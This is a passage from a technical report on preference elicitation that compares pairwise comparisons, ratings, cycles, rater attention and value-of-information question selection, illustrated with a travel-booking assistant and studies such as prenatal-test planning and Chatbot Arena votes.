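Extra information can separate a reply's average quality from the spread around that average. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds two absolute judgments about each reply: whether it passes a low quality threshold, and whether it passes a higher one. With thresholds at 0 and 1, a reply that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time must have an average quality of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. A reply that passes them 98% and 50% of the time has the same average but a standard deviation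 of only about 0.5. The method works as long as the thresholds mean the same thing throughout. In the paper's experiments, other reward models and language models supplied these judgments, so the results don't show whether people would apply the thresholds consistently.

Response time can also indicate how large a difference is. In the tilted-bar data, a choice alone indicated almost nothing about the size of the difference, but response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. ResponseRank ranks each person's comparisons by speed and fits larger utility gaps to the faster ones. It compares speeds only within one person's answers or a similar group, because some people are quicker than others. In simulations, it did as well as the Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83% of the data, but the response times were simulated too.

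### Which feature decided the choice?

The Bradley–Terry model can also use the weighted sum of features introduced earlier, u(x) = Σ βₖxₖ, as in A. Springall's version, described in *Bradley Terry model* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. The log-odds of choosing x over y are then Σ βₖ(xₖ − yₖ), and the analyst estimates the weights βₖ by maximum likelihood as before.

Suppose the travel assistant fits weights of 0.05 for each franc saved and 1.5 for each hour saved. If one ticket is 20 francs cheaper but an hour slower, the log-odds that the traveller chooses it are 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is a probability of 38%. Dividing 1.5 by 0.05 shows that an hour is worth 30 francs to her. If she answered twice as consistently, both weights would double, but an hour would still be worth 30 francs. Trade-offs are therefore safer to interpret than the weights.

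Fitting the weights is difficult because tickets differ in price and speed at the same time. If every pair the assistant shows her trades 20 francs against an hour, then weights of 0.01 per franc and 0.7 per hour fit her answers as well as the first set, since 0.2 − 0.7 is also −0.5. Under these new weights, an hour is worth 70 francs. A ticket that is 40 francs cheaper but an hour slower has the higher utility under the first set of weights but not under the second. A few answers about this ticket would settle which set is right, but even a thousand more answers to the old question wouldn't.

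In general, the differences between the options must vary independently across all the features. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) shows that this requirement grows when the answers reflect several objectives at once; its condition then requires at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences for k features, or 55 for ten. Even with enough differences, the answers determine only each option's total utility. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

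Pairs of language-model replies are rarely designed to meet such conditions. The better reply may be longer, politer and more accurate, so one choice doesn't show which of these the rater cared about. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people or their stand-ins give a reason with each choice, which can directly identify the relevant feature.

A weighted sum also assumes that the weights don't depend on which options appear together. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues tested this assumption on four datasets of human choices in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (2024). On each dataset, the best model that allowed for context reduced the standard measure of misfit by about 2 to 6% compared with Bradley–Terry. Most of the choices involved three or more options, where context effects are well documented. But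 the improvement was 5% even in a dataset of binary comparisons, where people judged which of two voting districts was more compact.

### Answers that go round in a circle

Contradictions become more serious when they form a cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a utility function that respects all three answers must satisfy u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C) ≥ u(A). This is only possible if all three options have the same utility, so methods that assume consistency can produce a trivial function.

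Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, treat inconsistent behaviour as random deviation from a true utility function. They learn from observed decisions, which this report calls revealed preferences. One of their algorithms processes all the observations together, and the other updates as they arrive, which suits people whose preferences drift. Both approached the true function after very few observations. Testing this requires a known true function, so the result shows that the algorithms work when deviations are random, but not whether people's deviations are random.

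Some cycles plainly aren't random. Consider three train tickets:

| Ticket | Price | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 francs | 3 h 00 min |
| B | 50 francs | 2 h 40 min |
| C | 60 francs | 2 h 20 min |

A traveller takes the faster train when the price difference is below 15 francs and the cheaper one otherwise. Among three tickets, she always chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. Each ticket wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a coin flip for each pair, even though her choices are completely predictable. If the tickets were part of a longer list, the fit would pull their scores together and might leave the rest of the ranking unharmed.

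An uneven cycle can make the fitted model contradict a clear majority. In the coffee example, A beats B 80 times in 100 and B beats C 70 times. If C now beats A 60 times, A has 120 wins in total, while B and C have 90 each. The fitted model rates B and C equally and predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, although A won only 40% of those comparisons.

Analysts can check whether cycles look like noise by comparing how often they run in each direction. Hamilton and colleagues note that under the Bradley–Terry model, the two directions are equally likely. With the original prediction of 90% for A over C, a taster who fits the model perfectly still produces a cycle in about one in nine rounds of three questions. But if her cycles nearly always run the same way, as the train traveller's do, they have a cause other than noise. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via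 Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits the log-odds into a part that comes from scores and a separate cyclic part. This keeps the cycles from distorting the ranking, but an AI system that needs a single number to maximize can use only the scores.

### When people overlook what matters

Cycles and misleading scores can also arise when a person has consistent values but doesn't pay equal attention to every question. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, where η is a default tendency, β is attention, and Δ is the true difference in value. The formula is based on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. When that effort is high, β is low.

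Suppose 60% of raters choose reply A over reply B, a log-odds of about 0.4. At least three explanations predict this result. Raters may have paid full attention (β = 1) and A may be slightly better (Δ = 0.4). A may be much better (Δ = 4), but few raters noticed (β = 0.1). Or B may be better (Δ = −1), and raters paid full attention (β = 1) but have a default of 1.4 in favour of A's confident tone. To choose between these explanations, an analyst must either restrict attention and defaults in the model or measure them separately.

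Xing proves that scores can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For the coffees with 80%, 70% and 60%, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1.39 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 1.83, so no scores can reproduce those probabilities exactly. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the sum is always zero, and the fitted scores are the true values on a different scale. The sum is also zero if attention is equal and each reply has a fixed appeal unrelated to its value, for instance because raters always favour concise answers. The scores are then wrong even though the model fits perfectly, which makes the error harder to detect. When attention varies from pair to pair, the sum is generally not zero.

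The last case explains the reversal described earlier, in which the fit ranked B above A although A was truly better. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A beat B and C 60 times each, for 120 wins. B beat A 40 times and C 88 times, for 128 wins, and it ranked first because its total was higher. The ranking also depends on how often the designers asked each question. If raters had compared A with B 150 times, with the same percentages, A would have ranked first.

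Even if the attention level β is known, inattentive people must give many more answers. When β is low, the number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better grows as 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many answers.

Xing looked for signs of these problems in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, the analysis covered 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise would produce on average. A difference this large would have a probability of 0.008 under the Bradley–Terry model. This is good evidence that no single set of scores exactly describes the votes. It is weaker evidence about attention, because pooling different people and prompts can also create cycles, and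 the excess faded when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Using one score per model also lost little information on average, about 0.0013 bits per vote after a correction for sampling noise, out of a possible one bit. We can infer little from that average about the rare comparisons in which one reply contains a serious flaw that most voters miss.

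## Which question should be asked next?

If the travel assistant only has to choose between the train and the tight connection, one bound query at probability 0.70 is enough. The traveller's answer shows whether L, the utility of lateness, is above or below 0.70, and this decides the ticket even though the exact value of L remains unknown. (If she can't decide, the tickets are about equally good for her and either will do.)

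Most decisions involve more options and outcomes, so one question rarely settles them. The system needs a way to compare the questions it could ask.

### What a question is worth

The value of information of a question is how much better the resulting decision is expected to be once the person has answered. For a yes-or-no question,

value = P(yes) × EU(best plan after yes) + P(no) × EU(best plan after no) − EU(best plan now),

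where EU stands for expected utility.

Suppose the assistant considers every value of L from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average is 0.50, so without asking it would book the connection, which is worth 0.70. If it asks the question at probability 0.70, there is a 30% chance that the traveller prefers the train. L would then lie between 0.70 and 1, making the train worth 0.85 on average. Otherwise the assistant books the connection. The expected utility after asking is 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.745, so the question is worth 0.045.

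A question at probability 0.50 is the best first question for measuring L because it would halve the range of L, but it is worth only 0.025 for this decision. A question at 0.30 is worth nothing, because even if the traveller prefers the train, L averages only 0.65 and the assistant still books the connection.

### The prenatal-testing study

Chajewska and colleagues used this calculation to choose questions for women considering prenatal tests. A plan consists of a choice of test, if any, and a decision about whether to end the pregnancy after each possible result. Their program works in a loop:

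1. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the utilities that a new patient might have. The program estimates it from the utility functions of earlier patients.
2. It finds the plan with the highest expected utility, using the average of each uncertain utility.
3. It estimates how much the patient would lose if the questions stopped now. To do this, it draws many possible utility functions from the distribution, finds the best plan for each, and averages the amount by which the current plan falls short. If this expected loss is below a chosen threshold, the program recommends the plan and stops.
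4. Otherwise, it asks the bound query with the highest value of information.
5. It discards all the utility functions that conflict with the answer and returns to step 2.

In the travel example, the expected loss before any question is 0.045. With a threshold of 0.05, the program would book the connection without asking anything. With a threshold of 0.01, it would ask one question, after which the loss would be zero.

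Chajewska and colleagues proved that in step 4 the program needs to check only the probabilities at which two plans are equally good, even though a bound query can use any probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a question concerns outcome x, and plan A is best if the answer shows that u(x) is low, while plan B is best if it shows that u(x) is high. If the utilities of different outcomes are independent, each plan's expected utility is a straight line in u(x), and the two lines cross at a point c. If the program asks at a probability below c, patients whose u(x) lies between that probability and c will receive plan B, although A is better for them. If it asks above c, some patients will wrongly receive A. Asking at c avoids both mistakes. In the travel example, the lines cross at 0.70. With n plans that could be best for some value of u(x), there are at most 2n − 1 probabilities to check for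 each outcome.

They tested the program on 51 utility functions that an earlier study had elicited from pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. They estimated the prior from four fifths of these functions, tested the program on the remaining fifth, and rotated the groups. The model had 108 outcomes, so asking four bound queries about each of the 106 unknown utilities would have taken 424 questions. The program needed far fewer:

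| | Looser loss threshold | Tighter loss threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Most questions for any patient | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss after the last question | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss for any patient | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover mothers of different ages, and the losses are on the usual utility scale from 0 to 1. The averages are impressive, but the threshold limits only the expected loss. With the looser threshold, at least one woman would have received a plan that was worse for her by more than a quarter of the scale.

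The questions were also fairly easy because few were close calls. On average, the first question was 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13. The gaps arise because the program asks about the probability at which two plans tie, which may be far from the probability at which a particular woman is indifferent.

These results come from a small sample of fifty-one utility functions, and the test used the same ones for every age. Chajewska and colleagues thought a woman's utilities for two outcomes involving a child with Down's syndrome were probably correlated, but they had too little data to estimate such correlations reliably, so they reported results for a prior that treated all the utilities as independent. Good estimates of the correlations might have reduced the number of questions, because one answer would then have been informative about several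 outcomes. The answers to the program's questions came from the stored utility functions rather than from women, so they were always consistent, and the test can't show how often real patients would have made mistakes.

Outcomes with many attributes are also hard to describe in a question. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* also chooses questions by their value of information, but most of its questions mention only a few attributes. It assumes that utility is a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of attributes. For a traveller, arrival time and the hotel's check-in hours might form one group, because a late arrival matters more if reception closes early. The assistant could ask about these two together and leave everything else at a default setting. It would still need to ask a few questions about complete outcomes to put the groups on a common scale. The method was fast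 enough for live use on a problem with 26 attributes.

### Planning several questions ahead

Chajewska and colleagues' program considers only one question at a time. Boutilier showed that this can make it stop asking too early. In his example, six outcomes are arranged in a circle. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes (utility about 0.95) and dislikes the other four (about 0.05), but the system doesn't know which two. It can choose any pair of neighbours, with a coin toss deciding which of the two the user gets, or a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75.

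Suppose the system asks about the first outcome and learns that the user loves it. The other favourite could be on either side. If the system guesses a side, it has a 50% chance of picking the right pair, worth 0.95, and a 50% chance of picking a pair with only one favourite, worth 0.50. The average is 0.725, which is still below the safe outcome's 0.75. No single answer can make the system give up the safe outcome, so each question on its own has a value of zero, and the system recommends the safe outcome without asking anything. Yet two or three well-chosen questions would identify the right pair and raise the user's utility by about 0.20.

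Boutilier solves this by planning the whole series of questions in advance. He treats elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for making a sequence of decisions when an important fact is hidden. The hidden fact is the user's utility function, and at each step the system either asks a question or makes its final decision. Each question carries a penalty that represents the user's time and effort. In the circle example the penalty was 0.02, so three questions would carry a total penalty of 0.06 and be well worth asking.

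This method needs a lot of computation because the system has to evaluate questions for every state of knowledge it might reach. Even with approximations, Boutilier's program took over three hours to prepare for one problem with only four outcomes, although it then chose each question in a fraction of a second. He called the results preliminary and reported that the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. A compromise that needs less computation would be to look two or three questions ahead whenever no single question seems worthwhile.

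### Deciding without a prior

A prior based on the wrong population can lead to a bad recommendation. Wang and Boutilier avoid this problem in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* by making decisions without a prior. They define a plan's regret as how much less expected utility it gives the user than the best plan would. The system considers every utility function that fits the answers so far, finds each plan's largest possible regret, and recommends the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest.

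Before any question, L could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The largest regret from booking the connection is 0.30, if L is 1, and the largest from booking the train is 0.70, if L is 0. The assistant would therefore book the connection. Asking the question at probability 0.70 reduces the largest regret to zero, whatever the traveller answers.

The two approaches can lead to different tickets. Suppose the connection has only a 0.45 chance of success, and most travellers in the records value arriving late at about 0.3. An assistant that uses the records books the connection, because 0.45 is more than 0.3. An assistant that uses minimax regret ignores the records and books the train, whose largest regret is 0.45, compared with 0.55 for the connection. This protects the rare traveller who hardly minds being late, but gives the typical traveller a worse ticket.

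Wang and Boutilier compared three rules for choosing questions. The first picks the question that reduces the largest regret the most when the user gives the less helpful answer. This rule often stalls, because in a large problem every question may have one answer that changes nothing. In their tests it always stalled within five questions. The second rule averages the improvement from the two answers. It can keep asking a question whose answer is already known, such as whether L is above 1, because it counts the large improvement from "yes" even though that answer is impossible. The third and best rule weights each answer's improvement by the probability of that answer. As long as some regret remains, this rule picks a question with at least one answer that will reduce that regret.

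This last rule needs a distribution over utilities, but only to choose the questions. If the distribution is wrong, the system may ask more questions than necessary, but its guarantee still holds. In simulated auctions with 27 possible decisions, the actual loss fell below 0.1 on average after five questions, while the guarantee took up to 20 questions to reach that level. A system that waits for a good guarantee will often keep asking after it has found a good plan.

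They also tested the rule on flights from Toronto to San Francisco, with 64 outcomes that combined delays, missed connections, traffic and lost hotel rooms. When the simulated travellers had similar utilities and the program had a rough estimate of them, it found the best flight for every traveller within four questions.

### Learning the whole utility function

Sometimes a system can't focus on one decision. Developers of a language model, for instance, don't know which replies it will compare later, so they want to learn as much as possible about people's preferences in general. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information an answer gives about the difference between two options' scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person chooses the first option. This is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.09 for a 90–10 choice, so close comparisons are more informative.

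A system's prediction of an answer can be uncertain for two reasons. The system may have too little information about what the person wants, in which case the question is useful, or the person may find the options nearly equal, in which case the answer is mostly noise. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes a measure, called information gain, that separates the two. It is the system's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's utilities were known. The best question is one whose answer is hard for the system to predict but clear to the person. According to the textbook, well-chosen comparisons can cut the cost of human feedback by 80%. It also describes a simulated car that drove erratically at first, learned to keep to its lane after 30 comparisons, and learned to avoid collisions after 70.

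Polyhedral methods approach the same task geometrically. Suppose a traveller's weights for price, speed and comfort add up to 1, so the possible weights form a triangle. Each comparison between two tickets corresponds to a straight line across the triangle, and her answer shows which side her weights are on. With more features, the triangle becomes a polyhedron, and each question cuts it with a flat plane. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes the best-known version, which Toubia and colleagues published in 2004. It looks for a pair of products whose plane passes through the middle of the polyhedron and shortens its longest dimension. This works well in practice, but nobody had proved that the polyhedron always shrinks to a point. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which may leave a long,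 thin region.

Wei and colleagues solve this by choosing the cuts first and then constructing products to match. In each round, they find the smallest ball that contains the remaining polyhedron and make cuts through its centre at right angles to each other. With N features there are N − 1 cuts per round, because the last weight follows from the others. They prove that each round multiplies the radius of the ball by at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)). For three features, the factor is about 0.71, so seven rounds, or 14 questions, are enough to shrink the radius tenfold. For 11 features, the bound guarantees the same reduction after 440 questions, but it is loose. The simpler method of halving the range of each weight in turn, which Ge and colleagues analysed, needs about 40.

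As with the halving method, the exact cuts can require strange products. One question in Wei and colleagues' worked example compares a product that scores 1, 1 and 0 on three attributes with one that scores 0.78, 0.60 and 0.39. They acknowledge that products may be easy to compare but unrealistic, or realistic but hard to compare.

### When an answer is wrong

The prenatal program, minimax regret and both polyhedral methods treat every answer as correct. Like the halving search for L, they can't recover from a wrong answer, and the guarantees of minimax regret and the new polyhedral method no longer hold after one.

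A mistaken answer may do little harm if only one decision depends on it. Suppose lateness is worth 0.71 to the traveller and she chooses the connection by mistake. She loses only 0.01 because the two options are almost equally good for her, which is also why the question was hard. But the mistake could matter more if the assistant keeps the answer and uses it for later bookings.

Boutilier's model allows for errors. If people answer wrongly 3% of the time and the traveller chooses the train, the assistant lowers the total probability that L is below 0.70 from 70% to about 7%, instead of ruling those values out. The possibility of error also reduces the question's value from 0.045 to 0.036. If the time and effort of answering count as a loss of 0.04, the assistant should now book the connection without asking. A weakness of the model is that it uses the same error rate for easy and hard questions,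 although people make more mistakes on hard ones.

Some polyhedral methods tolerate errors. Wei and colleagues describe a 2013 version by Bertsimas and O'Hair that assumes up to a certain number of past answers may be wrong. Bayesian versions replace the polyhedron with a probability distribution, so an unlikely region can regain probability if later answers support it.

### Moral preferences

Active learning can go wrong when the earlier answers that guide it are misleading, and this may be common for moral questions, where people often form their views as they answer. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, studied the problem with simulated people. Each answered up to 50 comparisons, and the researchers tested how well the fitted model predicted 1,000 new choices. They compared random questions with two active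 methods. One asked about the pair for which the current model's prediction was least certain, and the other, a Bayesian method, chose questions to maximize information gain.

In the first set of simulations, people changed their preferences partway through. Some began to consider only one feature, such as how long a kidney patient had been waiting. Others went from one feature to many, or switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions. It did so within 20 comparisons even after a complete switch. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. Both methods had used the early answers to choose questions suited to preferences the person no longer had.

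Keswani and colleagues also simulated people whose reasoning didn't fit the weighted sum that the program assumed. Some used if-then rules, some gave a feature more weight when another was present, and some relied on information the program didn't have. Active learning still helped when the mismatch was small, but its advantage mostly disappeared when the mismatch was large, because questions that are informative under the wrong model may be uninformative about the person.

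The effect of noise depended on its source. If people had fixed weights but made errors when comparing options, the Bayesian method beat random questions even at high noise levels. If their weights varied from one question to the next, neither active method had an advantage at nearly every noise level. So an analyst who knows only that people sometimes contradict themselves can't tell whether active learning will help.

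These results come from simulations with fairly simple decision rules, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. Nothing in the simulations was specifically moral, and a traveller who changed her mind about punctuality would cause the same problem. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to older answers or fitting a wider range of models, but most such remedies require some idea of the problem in advance. They also cite evidence that data collected through active learning are tied to the model that chose the questions. If designers later replace that model, the answers may suit the new one poorly, which is less of a risk with random questions.

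## Are binary answers easier to give than numeric ratings?

Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues preferred yes-or-no questions because they expected users to find them easier to answer than questions that ask for a number.

There are good reasons to expect binary answers to be easier. If the travel assistant asks the traveller to rate twenty hotels from 0 to 100, she has to decide what 0 and 100 stand for and still remember, by the twentieth hotel, what she meant by 70. Another traveller with the same tastes might never give more than 80. Choosing between two hotels requires no scale. Choosing between two tickets also doesn't require her to name the exact probability at which they would be equally good. Hui and Boutilier thought people could hardly ever do that with confidence. If lateness is worth 0.2 to her, she can easily turn down the late train for a connection with a 0.70 chance of success,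 even if she couldn't say whether her point of indifference is 0.15 or 0.25.

"Easier" could mean that an answer takes less time, feels less tiring or is less likely to be wrong, and these don't always go together. An easy answer may also give the assistant very little information.

### Comparing and scoring

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers either to give a number for every item or to pick the item with the larger value from each pair. To compare error rates, they turned the numbers into choices. For example, guesses of 30 and 35 for the ages of two people in photographs counted as choosing the second person as the older. A tie counted as half an error.

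| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
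| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task. However, the times are for whole tasks, and one comparison covers two items. Ten photographs require ten age estimates but could make as few as five pairs. With five pairs, each comparison would have taken about 6 seconds and each estimate 7, so the saving per answer would have been small.

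Only the last two tasks asked for opinions. Those tasks had no correct answers, so their "errors" measure how often workers disagreed with one another. Comparing reduced that disagreement by only 5 and 2 percentage points. The experiments are therefore better evidence about estimating facts than about expressing preferences.

These results show that scores don't necessarily contain all the information in comparisons, even though anyone who has a set of scores can sort them. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a follow-up, explains that they do only if both kinds of answer contain the same kind of noise. The workers evidently didn't compare two distances by estimating each in miles and subtracting.

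Scores also show how far apart items are, so many scores together might still give better estimates than many comparisons. To test this, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each group and fitted a value to every item, using Thurstone's model for the comparisons. For distances between cities, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, scores had a slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but this difference is tiny compared with the variation between draws.

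They also proved that both errors shrink at the same rate as answers accumulate, so the better format depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, not on how many answers there are. Their upper and lower bounds on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of more than 400,000, so a designer can't use them to work out how low the noise must be. They recommend trying both formats on a few items whose true values are known. That works for distances, but the true values of a traveller's preferences aren't known.

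### Rating and choosing between the same replies

Language-model developers face this choice of format when they collect human feedback. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual language-model replies. Separately, annotators chose the better reply in each pair or called the two equal. For 500 pairs, the ratings and the choices disagreed 59.4% of the time.

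Most of the disagreement between the two formats involved ties. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other didn't, while the two favoured opposite replies in about 14%. If we count a tie against a preference as half an agreement, the formats agreed 63% of the time. By the same measure, a single annotator who chose between replies agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Ordinary differences between annotators could account for much of the disagreement between formats. The formats also conflicted more often when the replies were close in quality, where a wrong choice usually matters least.

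Some of the disagreement seems to come from the format. In one pair, annotators who compared the replies chose a dense one over a dull one. When annotators rated the replies separately, they gave the dense one the lower score, partly because it seemed not to follow the instructions.

It is hard to say which format is more accurate, because any test of accuracy must also use one of them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. They then measured how often the selected replies beat those of a reference model. When human judges made direct choices, the model trained on choices raised this rate by 11.2 percentage points over unselected replies, and the model trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When human judges gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and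 5 for the model trained on ratings. Testing only with choices would have made choices look like much better training data.

### Time and effort

More recent studies have directly measured the effort of answering. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) asked 21 crowd workers to choose a magazine cover from AI-generated images that traded realism against vivid colour. They used four kinds of feedback and afterwards rated the mental effort of each from 1 to 5.

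| Feedback | Average time per answer | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two images | 2.8 s | 2.75 |
| Moving a slider to set a target or limit | 9.7 s | 3.75 |
| Ranking all the images shown | 11.5 s | 2.25 |
| Ranking some of the images shown | 16.7 s | 3.00 |

Choosing was by far the fastest. This suggests that people find it slow and tiring to express a preference as an exact number, but it isn't a direct test of choices against ratings, because the sliders set limits on qualities such as realism and didn't rate individual images. A faster method also isn't always less tiring. Workers found a full ranking less tiring than a choice between two images, although it took four times as long.

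Some comparisons take longer than three seconds. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) studied ten adults with paralysis who watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal. The researchers wanted to learn how fast the robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each participant tried three ways of giving feedback. Selecting settings on a questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and commenting freely in speech or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Comparing every pair of settings would have required 153 choices. Participants had made only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes.

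Participants took about 44 seconds per choice, so the full set would have taken nearly two hours. They also reported a heavier workload for comparisons than for free comments on every scale, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration. The study is small, and few designers would ask someone to compare every pair. A program that chose its questions well could have needed far fewer comparisons. Shankar and colleagues argue that even such programs ask too much of people with severe motor impairments, but they didn't test one. They also compared pairwise choices and free comments on time and workload, but not on whether each method identified the right settings.

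The difference between 3 seconds and 44 comes largely from how long people need to examine the options. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about books and long videos, where most of the effort goes into reading or watching. Someone who has just finished a book can rate it almost immediately and quickly compare it with another book they know, but comparing two unfamiliar books means reading both. The traveller's two tickets are easy to compare because each fits on one line.

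A binary choice can also cover more than two items. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had ten machine-learning experts train a simulated hopping robot. In one session, the experts chose between two video clips. In the other, they could choose between two groups of similar clips, and the program turned each group choice into several preferences between pairs of clips. In the group session, the experts supplied 86.7% more preferences in the same 21 minutes, and 10.8% of their preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% in the session with single pairs. The researchers could count mistakes because they had told the experts to prefer movement to the right, then height.

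The experts rated the group method as more efficient but harder to use. One said that choosing between two clips took less mental effort, even though the group method allowed more comparisons. Designers may therefore have to choose between asking many easy questions and asking fewer hard ones.

### How much information an answer contains

A binary answer contains at most one bit of information, which is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. A rating from 1 to 7 can contain up to 2.8 bits, and a whole number from 0 to 100 up to 6.7. The assistant would have to ask three binary questions to get as much information as one seven-point rating can contain.

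In practice, both formats provide less information than these limits allow. Comparisons of the distances between cities had a 17% error rate. If mistakes are equally likely in either direction, each comparison provides at most 0.34 bits about which distance is larger. At the 40% error rate for spelling mistakes, a comparison provides at most 0.03 bits. Ratings lose information when people use only part of the scale. About 80% of the ratings that Bansal and colleagues collected were above the midpoint, and 41% of their pairs were tied.

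An easy answer provides almost no information if the assistant could have predicted it. For a complicated decision, a slower but more informative answer may be worth the effort. Chen and colleagues tested this with an expert who planned radiation treatment for three past patients with cervical cancer and had 30 minutes for each plan. A good plan covers as much of the tumour as possible and spares the organs around it. For one patient, the plan that doctors had approved covered 95.6% of the tumour and exposed the bladder to 457.8 centigrays of radiation. The expert used sliders to find a plan with 96.0% coverage and 436.2 centigrays, which is better on both measures, but struggled to improve on 89.0% coverage and 556.3 centigrays when using pairwise choices.

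With sliders, the expert could directly tell the program that the bladder dose was too high. When the expert only chose plan A over plan B, the program had to infer which of the plans' six differences mattered. The comparison involved only one expert, and the slider system also had its own method for choosing which plans to show, so the answer format may not explain the whole difference in results.

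### When people rate by different standards

A thumbs up or thumbs down also contains only one bit, but it brings back the problem of private scales. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) calculates how much this matters in a model where everyone agrees on the order of the items. Each person gives a thumbs up to every item above a private threshold, so a lenient person approves of nearly everything and a strict person approves of almost nothing.

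Suppose a website wants to rank 100 hotels this way. The first person's ratings divide them into a better group and a worse group. The next person's ratings split one of those groups if their threshold falls inside it. Two neighbouring hotels stay tied until someone's threshold falls between them, and the website can only find that person by asking people for ratings.

A single traveller with a fixed threshold could only divide the 100 hotels into two groups, however many she rated. Villemaud and colleagues proved that the number of people needed to rank n items almost perfectly grows as n². Their formula implies that 10,000 people would still leave about one neighbouring pair of hotels unsorted on average, even if thresholds are spread the same way as quality. With comparisons, the number of questions grows as n log n, so fewer than 700 well-chosen questions would sort the whole list.

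The model makes comparisons look especially good because nobody in it makes mistakes and everyone agrees on the order. It also uses the coarsest possible ratings, and a seven-point scale would let each person distinguish between more hotels. But the basic problem remains whenever people use the points on a scale differently.

### Using both

Ratings and comparisons have complementary weaknesses. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) considers someone who must pick the best few job applicants, products or language models from a large pool. If they begin with comparisons, they may waste effort finding out which of the two worst candidates is better. Quick ratings can remove the weak candidates early, but the strong ones would probably all get a thumbs up, so comparisons can then separate them. Ratings also indicate how good the candidates are overall. The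 traveller might prefer hotel A to hotel B and still think both are terrible.

Fageot and colleagues simulated combining ratings with comparisons for 100 items. The simulation collected ratings first, then mostly compared the items that had scored well. They measured the correlation between the fitted and true scores, giving the best items the most weight. In one set-up, the correlation rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. Results were similar whether comparisons used 10% or 90% of the budget.

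The size of the gain depends on the simulation's assumptions. It counted one comparison as eight ratings against its budget, whereas workers in the 2014 experiments finished comparison tasks sooner than rating tasks. The budget allowed 100,000 ratings, or a thousand per item, which is more than any individual would give. When the simulation counted comparisons and ratings equally, chose pairs at random and gave all items equal weight, mixing the two brought no benefit. The result supports using quick ratings to narrow a long list, but it doesn't show how much effort this would save a real person.

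### Asking how much better

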